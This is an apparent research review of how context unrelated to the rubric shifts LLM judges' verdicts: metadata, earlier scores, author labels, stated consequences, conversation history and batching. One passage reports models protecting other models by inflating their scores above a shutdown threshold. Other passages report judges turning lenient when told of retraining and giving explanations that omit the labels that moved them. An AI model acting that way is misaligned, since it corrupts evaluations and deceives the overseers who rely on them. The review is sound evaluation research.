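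This test can miss small effects, because an excess of 3 or 4 points would usually fall below the threshold. Lukassen and colleagues also ran a control in which the prompt identified one of the assistants as a software engineer. In the median decision model, this neutral note changed about 4 verdicts in 100 beyond rerun noise. Notes that identified the assistant as a refugee, a woman or a member of another group that faces discrimination changed about 3 in 100, so the presence of a note seems to have mattered more than its content.

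Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar figure. Putting two unrelated sentences around a question changed 4.6% of the decisions of Jev, one of the eight models. Adding an observer's opinion changed 12.1%, so text that favours an answer had a much larger effect than unrelated text.

Lukassen and colleagues also sent their prompts to five LLM judges released in 2026. Repeating the prompts from the 439-question set changed 1.8% of verdicts for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 8.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 9.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Six of the eight decision models changed fewer than 0.3% of their verdicts on a rerun, so almost any flip in those six after a sentence is added is due to that sentence.

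The results for decision models are relevant to LLM judges because the two kinds tended to flip their verdicts on the same prompts. In a statistical model covering all the tests that should leave the verdict unchanged, their tendencies to flip on a given prompt had a correlation of 0.95. However, swapping the order of the answers biased all eight decision models and none of the five LLM judges from 2026, so the two kinds don't react equally strongly to every cue.

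### Text on the right subject with no bearing on the decision

The added text so far has been plainly off the subject, but a customer's file is more likely to contain text that is on the subject and still should not count, such as a complaint about the shop's packaging when the question is the refund amount. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, studied how such text affects models choosing between two options. The models were not grading work, but some of the tasks resembled grading with a rubric because they had fixed criteria and a single right answer.

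In one set of 24 tasks, a model had to pick the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. One task required a charger with at least 65 watts. Charger A supplied 65 watts and cost 49 Australian dollars, and Charger B supplied 60 watts and cost 44 dollars, so only A qualified. Before the task, the model read three customer reviews of one charger, about things such as the box, the label lettering and the tone of customer service. The reviews had no bearing on price or power.

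Zheng and colleagues tested five open models on these tasks. Without reviews, the models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. With reviews that either praised the wrong product or criticised the right one, the average was 19.9%. Nearly all of the increase came from praise of the wrong product, which raised its probability by 19 points. Criticism of the wrong product raised it by 17 points, so the models gave more probability to whichever wrong product the reviews discussed, almost regardless of whether the reviews were positive or negative.

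In the distraction test, by contrast, an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants did not bias any of the decision models. The reviews were longer than that sentence and at least appeared to evaluate the product. The effect also varied widely by model. Praise of the wrong product raised its probability by 30 points for Mistral Small 3.2 but only 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The largest effects came from tasks without a single right answer. In one, an arts centre has a new folding sequence for 80 sets of greeting cards, and the model chooses whether to try it on ten sets first or use it on all 80. Before choosing, the model reads a report on procedural changes in factories and workshops. The report describes either problems that appeared late in a production run or consistently reliable results, and it makes no recommendation for the arts centre.

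Across eight models and 24 such tasks, reports of failure lowered the share of less cautious choices by an average of 25 percentage points, and reports of success raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol made the less cautious choice 50.5% of the time with no report and 0.5% after reading about failures. Some of these reports are arguably relevant, because if new procedures often fail late in a run elsewhere, that is weak evidence for trying this one on a small batch. But weak evidence hardly justifies such a large change, and the reports are irrelevant for the chargers, where the specifications determine the answer.

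Zheng and colleagues also asked the five open models to accept or reject nine false statements about wind energy. After the models read a passage about another activity, average acceptance of the false statements rose from 13.7% to 28.2%. Acceptance of true statements on the same subjects stayed at about 89%. The passages contained no facts about wind energy, but some closely paralleled the false claims. For example, a model might read about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent oil changes before judging the claim that wind-turbine gearbox oil must be changed every 500 hours. Notes from a similar but separate case could influence a fact-checking evaluator in the same way if they appear in its prompt.

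Some judges reason before giving a verdict. When Zheng and colleagues turned on reasoning for one model, Qwen3-32B, in the caution tasks, the effect of reports of success grew by 24 points. Placing the report in a tool's response instead of a user's message didn't reliably remove the effect either, since four of the five open models still moved in the expected directions. Text in a tool log could therefore influence a judge even when the prompt clearly marks where it came from.

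### Weather

No published experiment appears to have added a weather report to an LLM evaluator's prompt. The nearest evidence comes from another part of the study by Zheng and colleagues, in which the five open models chose between buying and renting a home, wind and nuclear power, or remote and office work. As a control, the models first read a neutral Reddit passage on an unrelated subject, such as baking, bookbinding or astronomy. The table shows the average change in the probability of one of the two options in each pair.

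| Choice | Change after an unrelated passage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a home | +1.2 points | −2.2 to 4.1 |
| Wind power | −0.5 points | −2.5 to 1.6 |
| Remote work | +1.7 points | −1.3 to 4.2 |

All three intervals include zero. If an evaluator treats "rain" like a paragraph about baking, the weather should have little effect on its overall pass rate. The evidence is limited because each choice had only five tasks, and the intervals include shifts of up to about 4 points. The figures are also averages over tasks and models, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

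The effect of other harmless notes is the best guide to how a weather report would affect individual verdicts. Administrative notes produced excess flip rates of 0 to about 4 percentage points in the four safety judges, and the neutral note about a software engineer produced a rate of about 4 points in the median decision model. A weather report might therefore change a few verdicts in a hundred, mostly on borderline items.

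All of these experiments compared a prompt that contained the added text with one that didn't. The shop's status line always contains the weather, so any effect of having a weather report at all is the same every day. The report changes only between "rain" and "sun", which could have a smaller effect. There could still be some effect, because changing a date by a single day flipped some benchmark answers, in no consistent direction. If the weather worked in the same way, it might change which replies pass without changing how many do.

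A weather report could have a larger effect if it described problems. "Storm warning, 40 parcels lost today" resembles the reports of failure that made models more cautious in the greeting-card task, while "rain" is closer to the passages about baking. The shop's evaluator might ignore "rain" but hold more replies after the storm warning, even though neither affects whether the customer is owed €60.

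## Labels, earlier scores and stated consequences

Some metadata seems to offer a clue about whether a reply is good, unlike a version number or a weather report, even when the rubric makes it irrelevant. The shop's prompt might include the score of an earlier draft, the views of other agents, a label naming the author, or a note about what happens to models with low scores. In several experiments, these hints changed verdicts more than unrelated text did. However, the effects vary widely between judges, and some of the studies didn't measure rerun noise.

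### Earlier scores

Suppose the shop's evaluator gave a first draft 2.5 out of 5 because it promised €80, and the drafting model then corrected the amount to €60. The rubric covers only the current draft, so the earlier score shouldn't count. But revisions of poor texts are more likely than average to be poor, so a judge that is unsure about a text has some reason to use the earlier score.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether LLM judges' scores tend to move towards a number seen beforehand, an effect called anchoring. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt had no metadata, a second noted that the text was a revision, and a third added an attempt number and a prior score to the revision note. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it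 was unrelated to the text's quality, but they didn't tell the judges this.

The study ran each combination of model, text, prompt and temperature 100 times, for 192,000 calls in total. Averaging the results removes most of the random variation between runs, so the main uncertainty comes from having only 20 texts. The table compares scores given with the full metadata to scores given with none. Cohen's d is the change in score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

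| Judge | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
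| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The pass rate depends on how many scores are close to 4, so it doesn't always follow the average score. DeepSeek-R1's average fell slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's, but Qwen's pass rate fell twice as far. Scores for code reviews fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

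It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the number itself. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full block. The value of the prior score hardly mattered there, as failing scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had much the same effect. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1 showed ordinary anchoring, and its new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. A line fitted to those results gives a new score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after 3.9, compared with an average of 4.25 without metadata.

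Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test a block with an unrelated number in place of the score. That test would separate the effect of the score from that of the extra fields. They also used only failing scores, so we don't know whether a high earlier score would make judges more lenient.

The results matter most for systems that revise a text until it passes. Suppose a correct reply has an 80% chance of passing when the evaluator sees only the text, and a 58% chance when it also sees an earlier failing score, a drop similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The shop allows three more attempts before a staff member takes over. If the verdicts are independent, staff receive 0.8% of correct replies when the prompt omits the score and 7.4% when it includes it. Each failure also adds another low score to the next prompt.

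Earlier verdicts also make second opinions less reliable. In one test, GPT-4.1 rechecked the labels that a company's compliance classifier had given to 441 marketing messages, which humans had also labelled. The classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it saw no metadata, but only 25 when it saw the wrong label and the other metadata fields. On the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a wrong label.

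Of the 167 messages in this second group that GPT-4.1 got right without metadata, it switched to the wrong label shown on 17 (10.2%). Some of these switches may be rerun noise, because the researchers selected the 167 based on a single run. The drop in accuracy across all 219 messages is better evidence, since reruns alone shouldn't lower accuracy on average.

A judge can also rely too heavily on a record that is usually informative. When *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges a record of whether documents were current, the judges missed problems they had caught from the text alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again, but their false alarms rose to about the level seen with the text alone. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the text, without weighing the two for each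 document.

### Answers from other agents

In some systems, several models discuss a question before one gives a final answer. A judge that reads the discussion sees claims that may be wrong. If three support agents in the shop's log say the refund should be €80, their messages could affect both the drafting model and the evaluator.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of other people's views on the judge from their effect on the answer. A model answered a question alone, then again after reading the views of six named people. The researchers wrote these views so that all six, three or none were right. Judges then rated the same final answer from 1 to 5, once without the views and once with them. Any difference between the two ratings comes from the judge, because the answer is identical. Comparing the ratings that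 different final answers received without the views shows how the answers themselves changed.

The answers did change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average estimate was 14% with no other views, 33% after six wrong views and 9% after six right ones.

To measure the effect on the judges, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a judge's tendency to give a high rating is

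μ = α(θ − β) + γd.

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad. The variable d is 1 when the judge is shown six right views, −1 when it is shown six wrong ones, and 0 when the views are mixed or hidden. A judge with a positive γ rates the same answer higher when shown right views than when shown wrong ones.

On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.64 for Mistral-7B and about zero for Qwen2.5-7B. It was negative for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, so these judges rated an answer higher when the six people around it were wrong, perhaps because the answer looked better by contrast. As judges, Mistral would overstate the harm that wrong views do to answers, and Gemma would understate it. Averaging their scores could hide these errors.

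The formula has no term for a shift that stays the same regardless of what the six people claim, so γ wouldn't capture it if the extra text alone made a judge stricter.

Some judges separate right answers from wrong ones better when the prompt includes reliable information. Guerra and colleagues had the four open models rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the right answers averaged 3.9 and the wrong ones 2.3. With it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. The shop's order record is also reliable information, but another agent's guess about the refund is not.

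### Source and date labels

A label such as "written by an expert" is weaker evidence, because it describes the author rather than the work. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each pair. In one run, for example, they labelled the first text as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, and in another run they swapped the labels.

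The raw figures confirm that the reported verdict shift rate is a net shift, not a flip rate. With factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when that text was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950, which gives the reported shift of 30 points. The table shows the shift towards the first label in each pair.

| Labels | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
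| 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 points | 16 points |
| 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 16 points | 4 points |
| Expert or unknown | Factual answers | 18 points | not reported |
| Human or unknown | Factual answers | 7 points | 3 points |
| Human or unknown | Stories | 14 points | 6 points |
| Human or LLM | Factual answers | 4 points | 6 points |
| Human or LLM | Stories | 16 points | 22 points |
| LLM or unknown | Factual answers | 4 points | 5 points |
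| LLM or unknown | Stories | 4 points | 5 points |

*The Silent Judge* concludes that judges rank authors in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence for the full order is weak. A shift of 4 points on 100 pairs is too small to distinguish from chance, even if only four choices changed and all went the same way. The study never compared the expert label directly with the human one. It also doesn't report choices made without labels, so the 30 points could come from a bias toward 2025, a bias against 1950 or both.

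*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad and colleagues) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. Its GPT-4o figures for date labels are the same as before, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result. Every judge for which both studies give a date result favoured the newer label. The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku choosing between stories. Labels for the author's gender moved choices by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction, so the mere presence of a label can't explain the large shifts.

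An old date could be a fair reason to doubt a factual answer, since knowledge changes. That may explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted more strongly to dates on factual answers than on stories. But a story doesn't become wrong with age, so Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift is harder to defend. We can't infer much from these results about the shop's status line, because the labels gave dates of writing 75 years apart, while "Friday 16:52" is when the evaluator checks the text.

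The preference for human authors appears under different label wordings. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found it in both people and AI models judging literary style. The models still showed it when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when one text was attributed to an award-winning AI.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Over Logic?* that labels influenced people much more than models. They asked 505 people, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People rated comments with faulty reasoning 3.35 on average when the label named a human author, and 2.40 without a label. The models' ratings stayed broadly stable, and no difference between two labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

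The difference in task may explain the contrast with the earlier experiments. The models rated one comment at a time against a fairly definite standard, while the judges in *The Silent Judge* compared two texts with competing labels. The models were also newer.

The effect persists, though, with newer models and separate ratings. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each judge rated sets of 20 story elements that a model had picked from a common list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen them. The prompt described a set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's.

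Judges rated the sets 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label named the judge itself as the source. All ten shifted in this direction, while the true source made almost no difference. They rated each set three times under each label, and noise wouldn't favour one label so consistently. On research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it lowered the ratings for feasibility. If the shop uses the same model to draft and evaluate replies, a note saying so could raise the scores even where the model wouldn't have recognised its own work.

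### Stated consequences

The consequences of a verdict are not evidence about the work. The €60 is correct whether or not the shop retires drafting models that fail too often, but a judge told about the retirement might hesitate to fail a reply.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The responses included sound answers, subtly flawed ones, refusals and plainly harmful text. The baseline prompt was a single sentence about being a helpful assistant. The other three prompts added a note headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". One note said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently removed from service. The third said that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

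The headline result comes from subtly flawed responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With the note about deployment, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of them unsafe, down from 33.1%, or about 15 fewer out of 150 responses. DeepSeek-V3 had a larger drop on flawed answers to general questions, from 73.8% to 61.3%, but that set had only 80 responses.

The researchers conclude that stated consequences reliably make judges more lenient. Their full results support this much better on HarmBench than on WildGuard, their other safety benchmark. Each benchmark has 36 combinations of judge, note and response type. The share of unsafe verdicts fell in 30 of these and rose in 3 on HarmBench, while on WildGuard it fell in 16 and rose in 13. The researchers report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both benchmarks, but averaging their full results gives drops of only 0.3 to 2.6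 points.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun. They ran the DeepSeek-R1 judge at a temperature of 0.6, so some verdicts would have changed anyway. Suppose 15% of its verdicts on 150 responses flip on a rerun, equally often in each direction. The difference between two identical runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 9.8-point drop would still be unlikely to occur by chance in a single comparison, but it was the largest of many. Noise could explain most of the average shifts.

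All three notes also share one baseline run. If that run happened to produce more unsafe verdicts than usual, every note would seem to make the judge lenient. The paper's test of overall direction treats the 72 combinations as independent and counts unchanged results as lenient, so it overstates the evidence. Still, the other two judges ran at temperature zero, and their unsafe verdicts on the same flawed HarmBench responses fell by 4 to 7.3 points under every note, so noise is unlikely to fully explain those drops.

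The experiment also had no placebo text, although each note made the prompt longer and described an official evaluation. Such details can affect verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that more detailed prompts alone cut judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points in an answer-checking task. An equally official note about where the results will be stored could serve as a placebo.

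The direction of the effect also raises doubts about its cause. The researchers expected the promise of wide deployment to make judges stricter, since a mistake would reach more people, but it made them more lenient on average, as the two threats did. They suggest that any mention of high stakes leads judges to avoid conflict. Judges may instead be reacting to the official tone rather than the consequence. Weng and colleagues provide some evidence against this second explanation, since the administrative notes they added to a safety policy mostly moved verdicts towards unsafe, although their study used different judges and a different task.

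There is other evidence that models sometimes act on what will happen to another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight newer models took steps to protect another model after learning about past interactions with it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that these steps included inflating weak models' scores to keep them above a shutdown threshold.

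### Whether judges mention what moved them

The judges' explanations did not reveal the labels' influence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues measured the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of explanations that explicitly refer to the label. It was zero in every condition. Even when the labels shifted choices by 30 points, the judges justified their choices by clarity, completeness and similar qualities.

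The format made it less likely that the explanation would reveal the cause. The judge was prompted to give the number of the better text first and then a brief reason. A judge that follows this order has already chosen when it writes the explanation, so the explanation may justify the choice without describing how the judge made it.

The later study found some exceptions. On factual answers with date labels, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of explanations. Judges also mentioned labels that had little effect. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, although those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

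Gupta, Nair and colleagues searched the reasoning that the DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote before each verdict for signs that it had considered the consequences, and report finding none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this kind of bias.

Their search looked for fixed words and phrases, such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", so it would miss a sentence like "a harsh rating could end this model's service". The absence of any match is also suspicious, because the list includes "consequence", "production" and "permanently". At least one of these words should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and other harms. Before drawing conclusions from the lack of matches, the researchers would need to show that the search worked, for example by running it on passages known to contain the words.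 The full results also cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that the measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends on the detection method. Twelve open models answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint in the prompt, and Young collected 10,276 cases in which a model had changed its answer to match the hint. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of LLMs to check the cases without a keyword match raised this to 82.6%. A separate LLM judge looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer and found them in 69.7% of cases.

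The keyword search erred in both directions. When the hint was in metadata, the search put the acknowledgment rate at 59.8% and the separate judge put it at 69.9%, so the search seems to have missed some acknowledgments. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the search put the rate at 96.8% and the judge at only 53.9%. Many models had mentioned the opinion without clearly relying on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it.

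Even for simple metadata, a short keyword list can miss relevant mentions and match unrelated text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the keywords "metadata", "source" and "tagged". A search for these would miss "the file's label points to B" and match a discussion of a source of energy.

Young counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The studies of judges counted all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label or note hadn't affected. A better test would find the verdicts that change more often when the label or note changes than in reruns, and read the reasoning for those. Searching the shop evaluator's explanations for "Friday" or "queue" could miss a real effect of the status line, or find mentions where the line had no effect.

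## Queue state: earlier cases, batching and server load

The count in the shop's status line, "312 replies waiting", is one of several ways a queue can affect a verdict. The evaluator's conversation may also contain earlier replies from the queue, along with its verdicts on them. On the provider's servers, the shop's request may share a batch with other customers' requests, and at busy hours the provider may respond more slowly or run the model differently. The model's input includes the count and any earlier replies and verdicts, but no information about the batch or the load.

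### A stated number of waiting cases

No published experiment appears to have varied a stated queue length in an LLM evaluator's prompt. The nearest evidence on stated pressure comes from AI agents negotiating with each other under a time limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), some agents saw the limit only once, some saw the remaining time at every turn, and some saw a short reminder at every turn to act with urgency, which contained no numbers. The agents with the reminder closed the most deals, followed by those with the countdown.

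Telling the agents to hurry therefore worked better than giving them only a number. The shop's status line is more like the countdown because it gives a number without an instruction. "312 replies waiting, please work quickly" would be closer to the reminder and might have a larger effect. The comparison is limited, though, because a negotiator has good reason to settle before a deadline, while the length of the queue has no bearing on whether €60 is the right refund.

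The direction of any effect is hard to predict. Failed replies go to staff, so a long queue could make the evaluator more willing to pass replies. But the count could also have the same effect as the version tags and audit timestamps described earlier, which mostly moved safety verdicts towards unsafe. The results for other harmless notes suggest that a count might change a few verdicts in a hundred, and that changing "312" to "4" could matter less than adding a count at all.

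### Earlier cases in the same conversation

Developers sometimes send many items through one conversation to save tokens. The evaluator then reads its own earlier verdicts before each new item. If the shop worked this way, the evaluator might check the €60 reply after reading fifty other replies and its verdict on each.

*AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) tested whether such a history changes the next verdict. Twelve models from five providers judged 63 items, answering yes or no to whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was a healthy choice. Each model judged each item on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier cases from the same field. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. All of them were correct, so the model had no mistakes to copy. Temkit ran each combination ten times at temperature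 1, for 84,088 calls after removing duplicates.

In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer without one. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Temkit suggests that context affects the code verdicts more because "production-ready" is a vaguer standard than those used for comments and meals. These figures include some random variation between runs, but probably not much, because each answer is the majority of up to ten runs. In about 88% of the comparisons with enough data, the model had also given the same answer in every run without a history.

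The direction of the change is less clear, because the paper's conclusion conflicts with its own formula for the bias score. Temkit concludes that verdicts drift towards the answers in the history, and that a history of "no" has a stronger effect than a history of "yes". But the formula defines the score as the change in the probability of the history's main answer, or of "no" when the history is evenly split. A positive score therefore means the model moved towards that answer, and a negative score means it moved away.

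| Earlier answers | Average score | Meaning under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "no" became 11.3 points less likely |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "no" became 10.1 points less likely |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" became 5.3 points more likely |

By this reading, all three histories moved verdicts towards "yes". Temkit may have printed the formula incorrectly, but two other results in the paper support this reading. When judging code without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 13% and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 14%. Both averages rose after each of the one-sided histories. The raw counts for five forum comments, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?", show the same shift. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano called all five inappropriate in every run. After ten cases with mostly "no" answers, it called all five appropriate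 in every run.

A history of earlier cases most likely made these models more lenient. If so, the headline average shift of about five points is too low, because it combines positive and negative scores that represent movement in the same direction and partly cancel. If the three types of history had equal numbers of comparisons, the average movement towards "yes" was about 9 points. The scores for individual models mix signs in the same way, so they don't reliably show which models are most affected.

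The content of the history also mattered. Verdicts moved about 6 points further towards "yes" after mostly "no" answers than after mostly "yes" answers, as if a run of poor items made the next one look better. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a similar contrast when older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, scored documents for relevance to a search. The models tended to score a document lower if the earlier ones in the batch were highly relevant, and higher if they were not.

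Contrast can't explain the whole effect, because evenly split histories moved verdicts too. Temkit therefore replaced the 50 judged cases with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. After the factual questions, the probability of "no" on the code items fell by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, compared with 30 after the judged cases, and by 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 45. At least for these two models, earlier judgments had a much larger effect than unrelated text of the same general form.

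Five earlier cases had about the same effect as fifty. Temkit also reports that the position of the cases doesn't matter, but the test used can't show whether it does. The test placed five mostly "no" cases at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of fifty. The other 45 cases were evenly split, and an evenly split history had an effect of the same size for these two models, so the five cases seem to have added almost nothing.

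The model's answers changed the most on items it was unsure about, with a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the change. Part of this correlation is due to chance, because answers to uncertain items also vary more from run to run.

An experiment with better controls supports the conclusion that earlier cases make a judge more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three open models to check worked solutions to mathematics problems. People had already verified that these solutions were correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some conditions, the conversation contained an earlier case in which the model had checked a different solution and then repaired it. In a control condition, the conversation contained an exchange of the same length about another kind of task.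 The request to check the current solution was identical in every condition.

| Model | False alarms with no earlier exchange | Effect of the control exchange | Effect of the earlier case, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | +1.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −0.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −0.3 points | −8.8 points |

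When the researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the instructions, the earlier case lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. The control exchange had little effect, so the models were reacting to the earlier check and not simply to a longer conversation.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri say their result contradicts Temkit's, because they accept Temkit's account of the direction of the effect. If Temkit's formula and raw counts are right, the two studies agree. For Ministral, an earlier case in which the model had found an error lowered false alarms by a further 5.6 points, which matches Temkit's finding that mostly "no" histories moved verdicts furthest towards "yes". The two Qwen models didn't show this reliably. In one of them, 37 of the 50 supposed repairs still ended by calling the solution correct, so the test had hardly changed the history.

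The researchers also gave the models solutions that contained errors, and found that the models had become more reluctant to report errors in general, so fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean better judgment. The models showed no improvement in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, although the test was less sensitive to such an improvement. In the shop, a more lenient evaluator would hold fewer good replies but let through more replies with the wrong refund. This could be worthwhile if the evaluator had been too strict. The researchers examined 50 of the false alarms by hand and found that 82% were plain mistakes.

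Keeping earlier cases in the context also links verdicts that should be independent. If the shop's evaluator works through the queue in one conversation, its verdict on the €60 reply can depend on which customers wrote earlier. Sorting the queue differently could then change that verdict, even if every reply stayed the same.

### Other requests in the same batch

A judge that starts a new conversation for each item can still give different verdicts on the same item because of the queue on the provider's servers. Suppose the shop sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight, with the temperature at zero so that the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. The provider processes the prompt in a batch with many other requests at noon, but with only a few at midnight. The size of the batch can affect how the hardware rounds its calculations, even though the model doesn't read the other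 customers' text.

To score each possible next token, a model adds up long lists of floating-point numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of each addition, and the total can depend on the order of the additions.

In a hypothetical example, hardware keeps three significant digits. The score for "fail" is 10.1, and the score for "pass" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04 each.

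- If the hardware adds the contributions to 10.0 one at a time, the first addition gives 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The same thing happens three more times, so "pass" ends with 10.0 and the verdict is "fail".
- If the hardware first adds the four contributions together, it gets 0.16. Adding 10.0 gives 10.16, which rounds to 10.2, so the verdict is "pass".

The exact total is 10.16 in both cases. Real hardware usually keeps more digits, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

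*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains that the order of additions changes with the batch size because of how graphics processors divide their work. A processor has many cores that run at the same time. With a large batch, each core can take a different request and complete all of that request's additions. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. It may also switch to an instruction that suits small batches and adds the numbers in a different order.

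If an LLM server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce exactly the same answers. An individual customer controls only one of those requests, so the variation looks random to that customer. Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that random timing, a common explanation in which the order of calculations depends on which core finishes first, is not the cause in ordinary use of LLMs. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave the same result every time.

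Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that the order of additions caused the differences.

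Other requests can affect an answer in ways besides changing the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from a team that develops software for running models, also lists as a factor a cache that lets the server reuse earlier calculations, so an answer could depend on whether the server had recently processed a prompt with the same opening. Ayyagari lists two further causes. Some models send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. A provider may also send the same prompt to different hardware on different occasions.

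These small differences can change a judge's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety judges changed their choice between two answers when given the same prompt again at temperature zero. The paper attributes this partly to batching, but notes that such a small disturbance can change the choice only if the judge scored the two answers almost equally. Batching therefore mainly affects borderline items, and its effect on those verdicts is more or less arbitrary.

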